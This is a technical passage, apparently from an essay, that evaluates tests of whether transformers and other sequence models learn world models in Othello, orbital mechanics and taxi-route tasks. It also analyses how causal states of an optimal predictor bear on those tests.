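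Vafa and colleagues also varied the length of the line from two positions to five. Scores were high on the shortest lines and fell as positions were added, and the transformer consistently scored below the other models. Each position on a line of two or three has a different set of legal moves, but on lines of four or more, some positions share the same set. The decline is therefore consistent with a tendency to generalise by legal moves, although longer lines could also be harder for other reasons.

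### Why the Othello scores are harder to interpret

In ordinary Othello games, two histories that reach the same board nearly always contain the same moves in a different order, so a network could score well just by recognising which squares the players had used. To prevent this, the researchers chose one board and collected 210 ten-move openings, each a reordering of the moves that lead to it. These openings and their shorter beginnings give 2,100 positions.

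Pretraining lowered the different-state score of all five networks. The transformer's score fell from 0.84 to 0.62, a drop of more than five standard errors, while its same-state score barely changed. Taken at face value, these results suggest that pretraining on 20 million games of Othello made the transformer worse at learning about the board than it was without pretraining.

But the precaution works only for openings of the same length. Two positions drawn at random from the 2,100 have different numbers of moves nine times out of ten, and so different numbers of discs. A network can distinguish most of these boards by counting moves, without tracking which discs have flipped. This may be why the transformer with random weights did so well. Its agreement rate was 28 percentage points higher for identical boards than for different ones, compared with a gap of 9 to 21 points for the pretrained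 networks.

Random labels cause another problem. A hundred labels probably don't cover every board in the test, and because the labels are random, those for some boards carry no information about the rest. Suppose a learner knows every board perfectly and predicts a fixed default for boards without a label. If a share u of the test positions shows such boards, its different-state score would be

1 − u²,

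because two of these positions always get the same default. With u = 0.6 the score is 0.64, about the same as the pretrained transformer's. Vafa and colleagues give no Othello scores for a learner that has the true board, so it's unclear how far below the attainable score the networks are.

They do report what happens when the number of labels changes. For the pretrained transformer:

| Labels per run | Same-state score | Different-state score |
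|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.36 |
| 50 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| 500 | 0.58 | 0.85 |

The different-state score rises with more labels, as we would expect if unlabelled boards were holding it down. The same-state score is better evidence of a real weakness. A learner that predicted from the board would score 1 in every row, even on boards without labels, because it would give the same default prediction for every move sequence that reaches a given board. The transformer's score falls with more labels, and at 500 labels the transformer gives different predictions for 21 per cent of the pairs of sequences that reach the same board.

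### Grouping by legal next moves

If the networks don't generalise by state, they may be using something coarser. Vafa and colleagues suggest the set of legal next moves, since that is what next-token training rewards a network for knowing. Two histories belong to the same group if

Next(h₁) = Next(h₂),

where Next(h) is the set of moves that are legal after h. This is the Myhill–Nerode relation cut off after one symbol. On the line of five it gives three groups: position 1, positions 2 to 4 together, and position 5. In Othello, many different boards can share a group.

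To test the idea, the researchers split the different-state score between pairs of states that share their legal moves and pairs that don't. A network that generalises by legal moves should do worse on the pairs that share them. All five networks did, both on the line and in Othello. On the line, the pretrained transformer scored 0.63 for pairs that share their legal moves and 0.71 for pairs that don't. In Othello, it scored 0.46 and 0.63.

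The size of the effect is easier to judge by comparison with two hypothetical learners, one that uses only the state and one that uses only the legal moves. The table converts the scores to the share of pairs with matching predictions.

| Learner | Same state | Different states, same legal moves | Different states, different legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the state | 100% | 50% | 50% |
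| Uses only the legal moves | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| LSTM, line | 89% | 56% | 52% |
| Mamba, line | 79% | 62% | 53% |
| Transformer, line | 74% | 69% | 65% |
| LSTM, Othello | 78% | 74% | 70% |
| Mamba, Othello | 84% | 76% | 64% |
| Transformer, Othello | 85% | 77% | 69% |

On the line, the LSTM is much closer to the learner that uses the state. In both domains, the transformer is in between. It treats two boards with the same legal moves more alike than two boards with different legal moves, but less alike than two move sequences that lead to the same board, so it must also use information beyond the legal moves.

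The grouping cannot explain the low scores either. In Othello, the transformer's different-state score is 0.624 over all pairs and 0.625 over pairs with different legal moves. These scores can be this close only if at most about 1 per cent of the pairs share their legal moves, so the low overall score must come almost entirely from boards whose legal moves differ. On the line, about 39 per cent of the pairs share their legal moves, but the transformer's overall score would have risen only from 0.68 to 0.71 if it had done as well on these pairs as on the others.

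Vafa and colleagues also tested the grouping more directly by fine-tuning networks pretrained on a million games to output the whole board. The predicted boards often contained errors, but the legal moves on them frequently matched those on the true board. In one example, a visibly wrong board had exactly the same legal moves as the true one. The researchers conclude that the network often recovers just enough of the board to work out the next move.

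Some of these matches would happen even if the errors were random. A move in Othello is legal if it traps a straight row of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. A disc that is neither in such a row nor at the end of one can have the wrong colour without changing which moves are legal. The paper doesn't report a comparison with boards on which the same number of discs had been changed at random, which would be needed to show that the errors fall on harmless discs more often than chance.

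### Ordinary questions about the board

Few real tasks have random labels. Similar states usually have similar answers, and a network biased toward this pattern will be at a disadvantage when the labels are random. Vafa and colleagues also tried three more natural tasks in Othello: predicting whether black or white has more discs, whether black has more discs in the top or bottom half of the board, and whether black has more along the edges.

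Pretraining helped every network on each of these tasks. The transformer's accuracy rose from 75.4 to 95.6 per cent on the first, from 85.5 to 96.5 on the second and from 96.7 to 99.6 on the third. These gains are evidence against the idea that pretraining made the transformer worse at learning about the board.

The paper claims that networks with better inductive bias scores also do better on these tasks. It combines the two scores into a ratio, the same-state score divided by one minus the different-state score, and reports correlations with accuracy of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96. The paper gives these figures without signs, but recalculating them from its tables makes all three negative, so networks with higher ratios tended to do worse.

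Much of this comes from the RNN with random weights. Its predictions were almost random, which makes the denominator tiny and the ratio about 23, while the other ratios are between 1.4 and 4.5. But the correlations are still negative among the five pretrained networks alone, where the pretrained RNN has the highest ratio and the lowest accuracy on all three tasks. The published numbers therefore don't support the original claim, though five networks are too few to establish the opposite.

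Other work gives some support to the general idea that a better representation of the state helps later learning. Gupta and Leslie (2025), in *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, trained transformers on Rubik's Cubes and gave some of them the extra task of predicting the cube's state. The transformers given this task represented the state more accurately and improved more with later reinforcement learning, especially on hard cubes. With the amount of fine-tuning held fixed, the accuracy of a state probe strongly predicted the improvement.

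### Planetary orbits

For systems without a finite list of states, Vafa and colleagues replace "same" and "different" with degrees of similarity. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems until it predicted planets' positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). The state consisted of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. They fine-tuned the network on 100 small tasks whose answers were linear functions of this state, then compared which orbits it gave similar predictions for with which orbits a learner given the true state would treat as similar. The two matched poorly. They also fine-tuned the network to predict the force of gravity and searched for a formula that fit its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², but the search gave a different, nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar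 systems. The same search recovered Newton's law from a learner given the true state.

The orbit experiment has attracted the most published criticism. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the failure to how the data encode positions. The original network receives each coordinate as one of 7,000 symbols, and neighbouring symbols start training with unrelated vectors. In the released network, the best linear readout of a coordinate from these vectors has an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit appears as four blurred clouds. Without accurate positions, a network can't calculate the distances the force depends on.

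Liu and colleagues then trained transformers on continuous coordinates, adding noise to the inputs to stop errors from building up. When a network could use 100 earlier positions, its activations encoded the shape of the orbital ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When it could use only two, its activations encoded the force better than the ellipse, with an R² of about 0.999 for the force. In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, a blog post about this work, Liu argues that several world models can fit one task equally well, and that a network that lacks Newton's model may have Kepler's instead.

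This is a good objection to the orbit test in particular. An ellipse, the planet's place and direction of travel on it, and the star's mass together determine the planet's position and velocity, so the two descriptions contain the same information. But the orbit tasks are linear in Newton's quantities, so a network that already represents the orbit in those terms has an advantage. Such a change of description would not affect the finite-state scores.

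### Whether fine-tuning changes what it measures

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) object that fine-tuning can destroy the knowledge it is supposed to reveal. They repeated the orbit experiment and compared several ways of extracting the force from the same network, testing each on 50 sets of unfamiliar orbits.

| Method | Correlation with the true force |
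|---|---|
| Linear readout of the raw positions | 0.45 |
| Linear readout of the frozen network | 0.91 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 0.05 |

During full fine-tuning, the activations in the deeper layers changed drastically and encoded speed and distance less well. Fine-tuning can also make a network seem to have encoded more than it did. On simulated supernovae, which the networks predicted badly, a fixed linear readout of the frozen networks never exceeded a correlation of about 0.2, but full fine-tuning reached 0.71. Internò and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned network had learned the task from scratch.

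They blame the collapse partly on narrow training data, since every star in the fine-tuning set had the same mass. Narrow data can't fully explain the original result, because Vafa and colleagues obtained their nonsensical formulas after fine-tuning on about 9,000 systems with varied masses.

The objection also matters less if the question is how a network learns. In that case, a network that represents the force but loses it during fine-tuning has a poor inductive bias, which the method is meant to detect. But the result then depends on the fine-tuning procedure as well as the network, and a gentler procedure might give a different result.

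Internò and colleagues didn't test the line or Othello. In the original paper, the pretrained transformer's Othello scores were nearly the same after 50, 100 and 500 steps of fine-tuning, at about 0.71 and 0.62. If fine-tuning were steadily erasing the model's representation of the board, the scores should have worsened, though the damage could also have happened in the first few steps.

A preference for legal-move groups doesn't show that finer knowledge is missing, either, an objection Beckmann and colleagues base on the taxi model. They didn't fine-tune that model on new tasks, so it isn't known whether it would generalise by intersection or by legal turns. One test would be to give each intersection a random label and train the model to predict it, once by fine-tuning all the weights and once by training only a new output layer on the frozen activations. If the frozen version generalised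 by intersection and the fine-tuned one by legal turns, the coarse grouping would come from the fine-tuning and not from a gap in what the model represents.

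## How the tested states relate to the causal states of an optimal predictor

The compression and distinction tests compare a model with a set of rules, but next-token training pushes it towards the probabilities in its data. A model that matched those probabilities exactly would not always pass the tests. To work out how this ideal predictor would score, we need a definition of state based on probability instead of legality, and the standard one is the causal state.

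### States defined by probability

Crutchfield and Young introduced causal states in 1989, in work on how to measure structure in physical processes. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, proved the main theorems about them. Let P(z | x) be the probability that the data continue with the string z after the history x. Two histories x and y belong to the same causal state if

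P(z | x) = P(z | y), for every continuation z.

The relation that defines causal states is the Myhill–Nerode relation with "equally probable" in place of "equally legal", an analogy Shalizi and Crutchfield point out. The procedure for finding the states is also similar. It groups histories by the probabilities of the next symbol, splits the groups by the probabilities of the next two symbols, and continues with longer strings until no group splits further.

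Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that the causal state predicts the future as well as the whole history does, and that no other equally good set of states needs less memory. The causal state and the next symbol together also fix the next causal state. *The Origins of Computational Mechanics* (2017) describes the resulting machine as the "unique optimal predictor of minimal size". (Its usual name is the ε-machine, but this ε has nothing to do with the acceptance threshold.)

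Grouping histories only by their next-symbol probabilities would give fewer states, but those states could not be updated. In the corridor, positions 2 and 3 would form one group, so after the move R the walker could be at 3 or against the wall at 4. Shalizi and Crutchfield note that causal states are the best choice only for the hardest task, predicting futures of every length.

### One legal state, two causal states

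Two histories x and y are in the same causal state when P(z | x) = P(z | y) for every continuation z. If continuations have nonzero probability in the data exactly when they are legal, then x and y also have the same legal continuations, which puts them in the same Myhill–Nerode state. Under that condition, causal states are at least as fine as Myhill–Nerode states.

They can be strictly finer. Take a sequence of 0s and 1s in which each symbol repeats the one before it 90 per cent of the time:

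P(1 after 0) = 0.1 and P(1 after 1) = 0.9.

Every string is legal, so there is only one Myhill–Nerode state. But the future depends on the last symbol, so there are two causal states. (If a fair coin decides the first symbol, the empty history is a third.)

A model that always gives 0 and 1 equal probability knows exactly what is legal here. It would score 1 on the compression test, and the distinction test would have no pair of states to compare. Yet its loss is 1 bit per symbol, while the ideal predictor's is

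−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits.

A perfect test score can therefore go with more than twice the lowest possible loss.

The ideal predictor can also fail where the ignorant model passes. Suppose each symbol matches the previous one with probability 0.995. The ideal predictor gives a switch a probability of 0.005, which is below the usual threshold of 0.01, so it counts as accepting only 0s after the history 0 and only 1s after the history 1. Both histories lead to the same Myhill–Nerode state, so the test counts this difference as fragmentation even though the predictor's probabilities are correct.

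### Rides that follow the shortest route

The proof above assumes that every legal continuation sometimes occurs. Shortest-path taxi rides violate this assumption. A small grid illustrates how this affects the ideal predictor's scores.

A grid of nine intersections in three rows of three, with two-way streets between neighbours, has 12 blocks and so 24 legal moves. If the blocks differ slightly in length, so that every trip has exactly one shortest route, then for a given destination there is one right move at each of the other eight intersections, because the rest of a shortest route is itself a shortest route. The ideal predictor gives these eight moves a probability of 1 and the other 16, two thirds of the legal moves, a probability of 0. By the same argument, the share of legal moves given a probability of 0 on the Manhattan graph, with 9,846 links and 4,580 intersections, is about 53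 per cent for each destination.

The causal states can be coarser than the street map. Six trips on the grid go one block east, each with a different pair of intersection and destination. Because all six have the same future, "east" and then the end of the ride, they form a single causal state. A minimal ideal predictor therefore does not need to represent the taxi's location once the rest of the route is determined.

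These effects lower the distinction scores. Compare a taxi at the centre of the grid with one a block further north, both bound for the north-east corner. Three continuations of up to two moves are legal from the centre and illegal from the other intersection:

- north
- east, then north
- west, then north

The shortest route from the centre uses either the first or the second of these. The ideal predictor accepts only the one on its route, so its recall is 1/3.

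Precision can fall to 0. Suppose two taxis are both at the centre, one bound for the intersection to the east and the other for the one to the west. The predictor accepts "east" after the first history and rejects it after the second. But "east" is legal after both, so the only continuation that the predictor treats differently should be accepted in both cases.

Vafa and colleagues compare their models with the true street map, which scores 1 on every metric, but not with an ideal predictor of the training rides. Without that comparison, we cannot tell how much poor prediction contributes to the shortest-paths model's low recall (0.20) and precision (0.35).

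Its compression score of 0.10 is low, and the choice of rides would not cause a low score in a perfectly trained model. If two shortest routes reach the same intersection and have the same destination, the rest of the route is the same, so the ideal predictor accepts the same continuation after both. The test also discards histories that the model rejects, which for an ideal predictor means every history that isn't a shortest route. The ideal predictor would therefore pass on all the remaining pairs.

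A real network gives some wrong turns a probability above 1 per cent, so its test includes histories with wrong turns. These histories never occur in the data, so P(z | x) is zero divided by zero and their causal state is undefined. Shalizi and Crutchfield make the same point about their uniqueness theorem, which allows two ideal predictors to disagree completely about histories of probability zero. A detour gives a shortest-paths model one of these histories, and its predictions then depend on how the network happens to generalise, which lower training loss wouldn't necessarily improve.

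### Rides that wander at random

In the random-walk data, any legal route within the training length limit has some chance of occurring, so the causal states are defined for every history in the compression test. These states include one piece of information that the street map leaves out.

Each of these rides has a random starting intersection, a length drawn evenly between 3 and 100, and an even choice among the exits at every step. If we treat the length as a number of moves, the probability of a ride is

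1/4,580 × 1/98 × (1/number of exits, multiplied over all the intersections the taxi leaves).

Suppose the taxi is at intersection v after t moves, with destination d. Every way to finish the ride shares the same origin and first t moves, so those factors cancel when we compare one finish with another. The comparison then depends only on the walks from v to d that keep the total length between 3 and 100, each weighted by its own exits. The value of t still matters because it determines how many moves can remain. The causal state is therefore the combination of position, destination and number of moves made.

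To get the next-move probabilities, let W(v, d, t) be the total weight of these finishing walks. If v has k exits and one of them leads to u, the ideal probability of taking it is

(1/k) × W(u, d, t + 1) / W(v, d, t).

In the corridor, the number of moves left can matter a lot. If the walker is at position 2, knows that the walk will end at position 4, and has at most two moves left, only RR works, so L has probability 0. With at most four moves left, four walks work.

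| Walk | Weight |
|---|---|
| RR | 1/4 |
| LRRR | 1/8 |
| RLRR | 1/16 |
| RRLR | 1/8 |

The weights add up to 9/16, and the only walk that starts with L has weight 1/8, so L has a probability of 2/9. The position and destination are the same in both cases, and L is legal in both, but the ideal predictor accepts L in only one of them.

A compression test that compared a short history with a long one would count this as an error. Vafa and colleagues avoid the problem by giving both histories in a pair the same number of moves. The histories then share a position, a destination and a move count, so they are in the same causal state. An ideal predictor gives every continuation the same probability after both, so its compression score is 1 at any threshold. The trained model's score of about 0.5 is therefore a real departure from ideal prediction, even though the model was not trained to recover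 the street map.

A transformer of this kind can tell how many moves have been made because it receives a vector for each place in the sequence, but the random-walk model seems to make less use of this than it should. Every ride in the data reaches its destination, so an ideal predictor would always arrive within the move limit. Beckmann and colleagues found that the model arrived on 81 per cent of rides between random pairs. They explain that it imitates the wandering of its training rides, which often leaves too few moves to finish. An ideal predictor would stop wandering as the limit approached and reject turns that made the destination unreachable. Because those turns are legal, rejecting them would lower its distinction recall, so the model's recall of 1.00 may be slightly higher than an ideal predictor's.

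### What it costs to merge two states

An ideal predictor never merges histories whose next-symbol probabilities differ, but a nearly ideal one can, and the price is easy to calculate. Suppose two states have next-symbol distributions P₁ and P₂ and together account for a share f of all steps. Within that share, the states have weights w₁ and w₂, which add up to 1. A model that can't tell them apart does best to predict the weighted average

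M = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂.

The entropy H(P) is the lowest average loss, in bits, for symbols drawn from P. Merging the states therefore raises the loss per symbol by

f × [H(M) − w₁H(P₁) − w₂H(P₂)].

The quantity in brackets is the weighted Jensen–Shannon divergence of the two distributions. It is never negative and is zero only if the distributions are equal, which Shalizi and Crutchfield use to prove that a predictor as good as the optimal one must distinguish between causal states. It is also at most 1 bit, because the model is missing only which of two states the process is in.

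In a long run of random walks along the four-position corridor, the walker spends a sixth of its time at each end and a third at each of the middle positions. Merging positions 1 and 2 means predicting R with probability 2/3 at both, which increases the prediction loss by about 0.13 bits per move. Merging 2 and 3 doesn't increase the loss until the walker reaches a wall.

The later loss from merging states can be tiny. In a corridor with a hundred positions, the walker is at one of the ends on one move in 99. A model that merged all hundred positions and always gave the two directions equal probability would lose an extra bit only on those moves, which averages about 0.01 bits per move. The ideal loss is about 0.99 bits per move, so a model with no knowledge of the position comes within about 1 per cent of it.

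The factor f explains why training can leave errors in rare states. States late in a ride but still far from the destination, where the taxi model tends to lose the taxi's position, make up 0.1 per cent of training steps. Merging these states in pairs would raise the loss by at most 0.001 bits per token. Even if the model kept no information about the taxi's position in any of them, the loss would rise by at most about 0.003 bits per token, because there are only nine symbols and log₂ 9 ≈ 3.2. The tests weight states differently. On rides between random pairs of points, these states are 54 times as common as in training.

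A gain of 0.001 bits per token still adds up to 4.7 million bits over the 4.7 billion tokens of the random-walk set, so the data contain plenty of evidence for keeping these states apart. But this evidence is hard for gradient descent to use, because it appears in at most a few tokens per thousand and is mixed with much larger gains available elsewhere.

### Why duplicates cost nothing

Splitting a causal state need not make predictions worse, whereas merging two does. Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that a set of states predicts as well as the causal states if and only if each of its members lies inside a single causal state, apart from histories of probability zero. A network can therefore have two internal versions of the same position, such as one for walkers who arrived from the left and another for those who arrived from the right. The loss is still minimal as long as both versions give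 the right probabilities.

The only disadvantage of splitting causal states is that the predictor needs more memory. If it splits every causal state into two equally common copies, it has to store one more bit, and next-token training doesn't penalize the extra storage. This is also why *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* can prove that its objective yields a belief state, but not that this belief state is the smallest one.

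Output tests can't detect such duplicates, because the compression test compares only what the model accepts after each history. It detects fragmentation only when the copies give different answers. This could easily happen in practice, because each copy learns from only part of the data, so a rare turn might end up just above the threshold in one copy and just below it in the other. Duplicates could also become detectable when a network learns a new task, because a label learned for one copy may not carry over to the other. This is one possible reason for the low same-state scores in the experiments with random labels.

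So low loss on its own favours distinction over compression. Merging distinct states raises a model's loss in proportion to how often those states occur, but a model can keep as many copies of the same state as its capacity allows without raising its loss. The random-walk taxi model's recall of 1.00 and compression of about 0.5 fit this pattern, though the compression test's stricter scoring would also contribute to the gap.

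### When probabilities are only approximately equal

A trained network rarely gives exactly the same probabilities after two different histories, so the literal definition of a causal state would put nearly every history in its own state. Any practical version needs a rule for which differences to ignore.

Carrasco, Mayr and Yovine (2024), in *Congruence-Based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata*, set out a general form. Let m(h) be a model's next-symbol distribution after the history h, and choose some rule for when two distributions count as the same. Then x and y are equivalent if

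m(xw) and m(yw) count as the same, for every continuation w.

Different rules give different states:

| Two distributions count as the same if | Resulting states |
|---|---|
| the same symbols have nonzero probability | Myhill–Nerode states |
| all probabilities are equal | causal states |
| the same symbols are among the r most likely | states for top-k acceptance |
| each probability falls in the same interval, such as 0 to 1/3 | rounded causal states |

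The first two matches ignore the model's predictions after continuations that can't occur. The acceptance threshold fits the same scheme, where two predictions match if they give the same symbols a probability above ε.

All these rules are transitive, meaning if A counts as the same as B, and B as the same as C, then A counts as the same as C. Every history therefore belongs to exactly one class. If there are finitely many classes, Carrasco and colleagues prove that an algorithm can learn the smallest matching automaton by querying the model's predictions after chosen strings. The proof also requires a way to check whether a proposed automaton matches the model everywhere, which is harder. For a neural network, sampling can only partly check this.

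A tolerance rule, which treats two distributions as the same if no probability differs by more than, say, 0.15, isn't transitive. Suppose a model's probability for some symbol is 0.4 after one history, 0.5 after another and 0.6 after a third. Under this rule, 0.4 matches 0.5 and 0.5 matches 0.6, but 0.4 doesn't match 0.6. The middle history could be grouped with either of the others, and the model's predictions give no basis for choosing. In one of Carrasco and colleagues' examples, this choice determines whether the automaton has two states or three.

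In another of their examples, the model predicts the only symbol, a, with probability 0.4 after histories of some lengths and 0.6 after all others. A one-state automaton that always predicts 0.5 is never off by more than 0.1, which is within the tolerance. But if the gaps between the lengths that give 0.4 keep growing, the model has infinitely many histories of which no two match, because for any two of them some continuation leads to 0.4 after one and 0.6 after the other. The histories therefore cannot be sorted by tolerance into finitely many groups, even though one state is enough to approximate the model.

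Fixed cut-offs avoid this problem, but, like the acceptance threshold, they separate nearly equal probabilities that fall on opposite sides of a cut-off. Replacing legality with rounded probabilities would create more places where this can happen. For a test of pairs, it may be better to report how much the model's predictions differ after the two histories than to sort histories into classes. This would measure the size of each mismatch but would not produce a list of states.

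### When the history leaves the state uncertain

So far, the history has always determined the position. Now suppose the walker starts at a random position in the four-position corridor and the model receives only the moves. After R, the walker could be at 2, 3 or 4. After RRR, it must be at 4, and from then on the model can track it exactly.

Before it synchronises with the states the process keeps returning to, the ideal predictor has to track a probability for each possible position. Shalizi and Crutchfield call the states it passes through during this period transient causal states. *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026) describes them as the computational effort needed to synchronise.

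Which continuations are legal depends only on which positions are possible. The histories L and RL both leave positions 1, 2 and 3 possible, so the same continuations are legal after both, but the probabilities of those continuations differ.

| History | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Probability that the next move is R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.625 |
| RL | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.700 |
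| RLRL | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.722 |

Every further RL makes position 2 less likely without ruling it out, because a walker at 2 would have had more chances to do something else. Each row is a new causal state, so there are infinitely many causal states but only 11 Myhill–Nerode states, one for each of the ten sets of positions that can arise and one for impossible strings.

In this setting, a threshold can make an ideal predictor fail even though the rules are simple. The continuation LRRR is legal only from position 2. After the history L, the ideal predictor gives the final R a probability of 0.25. After seven repetitions of RL, that probability is below 0.01, so the predictor counts as rejecting a continuation that is still legal. The tests' assumption that a deterministic automaton describes the domain holds here, because those 11 states form one. The failure comes from treating improbable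 moves as illegal. For data like these, a better target is the distribution over positions, and the work on belief state geometry in transformers looked for such distributions in the activations.

The noisy-shortest-paths taxi dataset has the same hidden uncertainty. Each ride follows the shortest route on one of 50 altered maps, and the model isn't told which. The moves so far are evidence about the map. If a taxi has detoured around an avenue, that avenue is probably slow on its map, which affects the rest of the route. Two taxis at the same intersection with the same destination can therefore have different futures. With at most 50 routes to consider, any turn that remains possible has a probability of about 2 per cent or more, which is above the threshold. An ideal predictor would therefore accept different turns after the two histories and fail the test on that pair.

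| Training rides | What determines the future | Compression score of an ideal predictor | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | intersection and destination | 1 | 0.10 |
| Noisy shortest paths | intersection, destination and the altered maps that fit the route so far | below 1 | 0.05 |
| Random walks | intersection, destination and number of moves made | 1 | 0.50 |

The middle score's distance below 1 would depend on how often the altered maps disagree about the rest of a route. Nobody appears to have calculated it, though calculating it would require only the 50 maps and the street graph.
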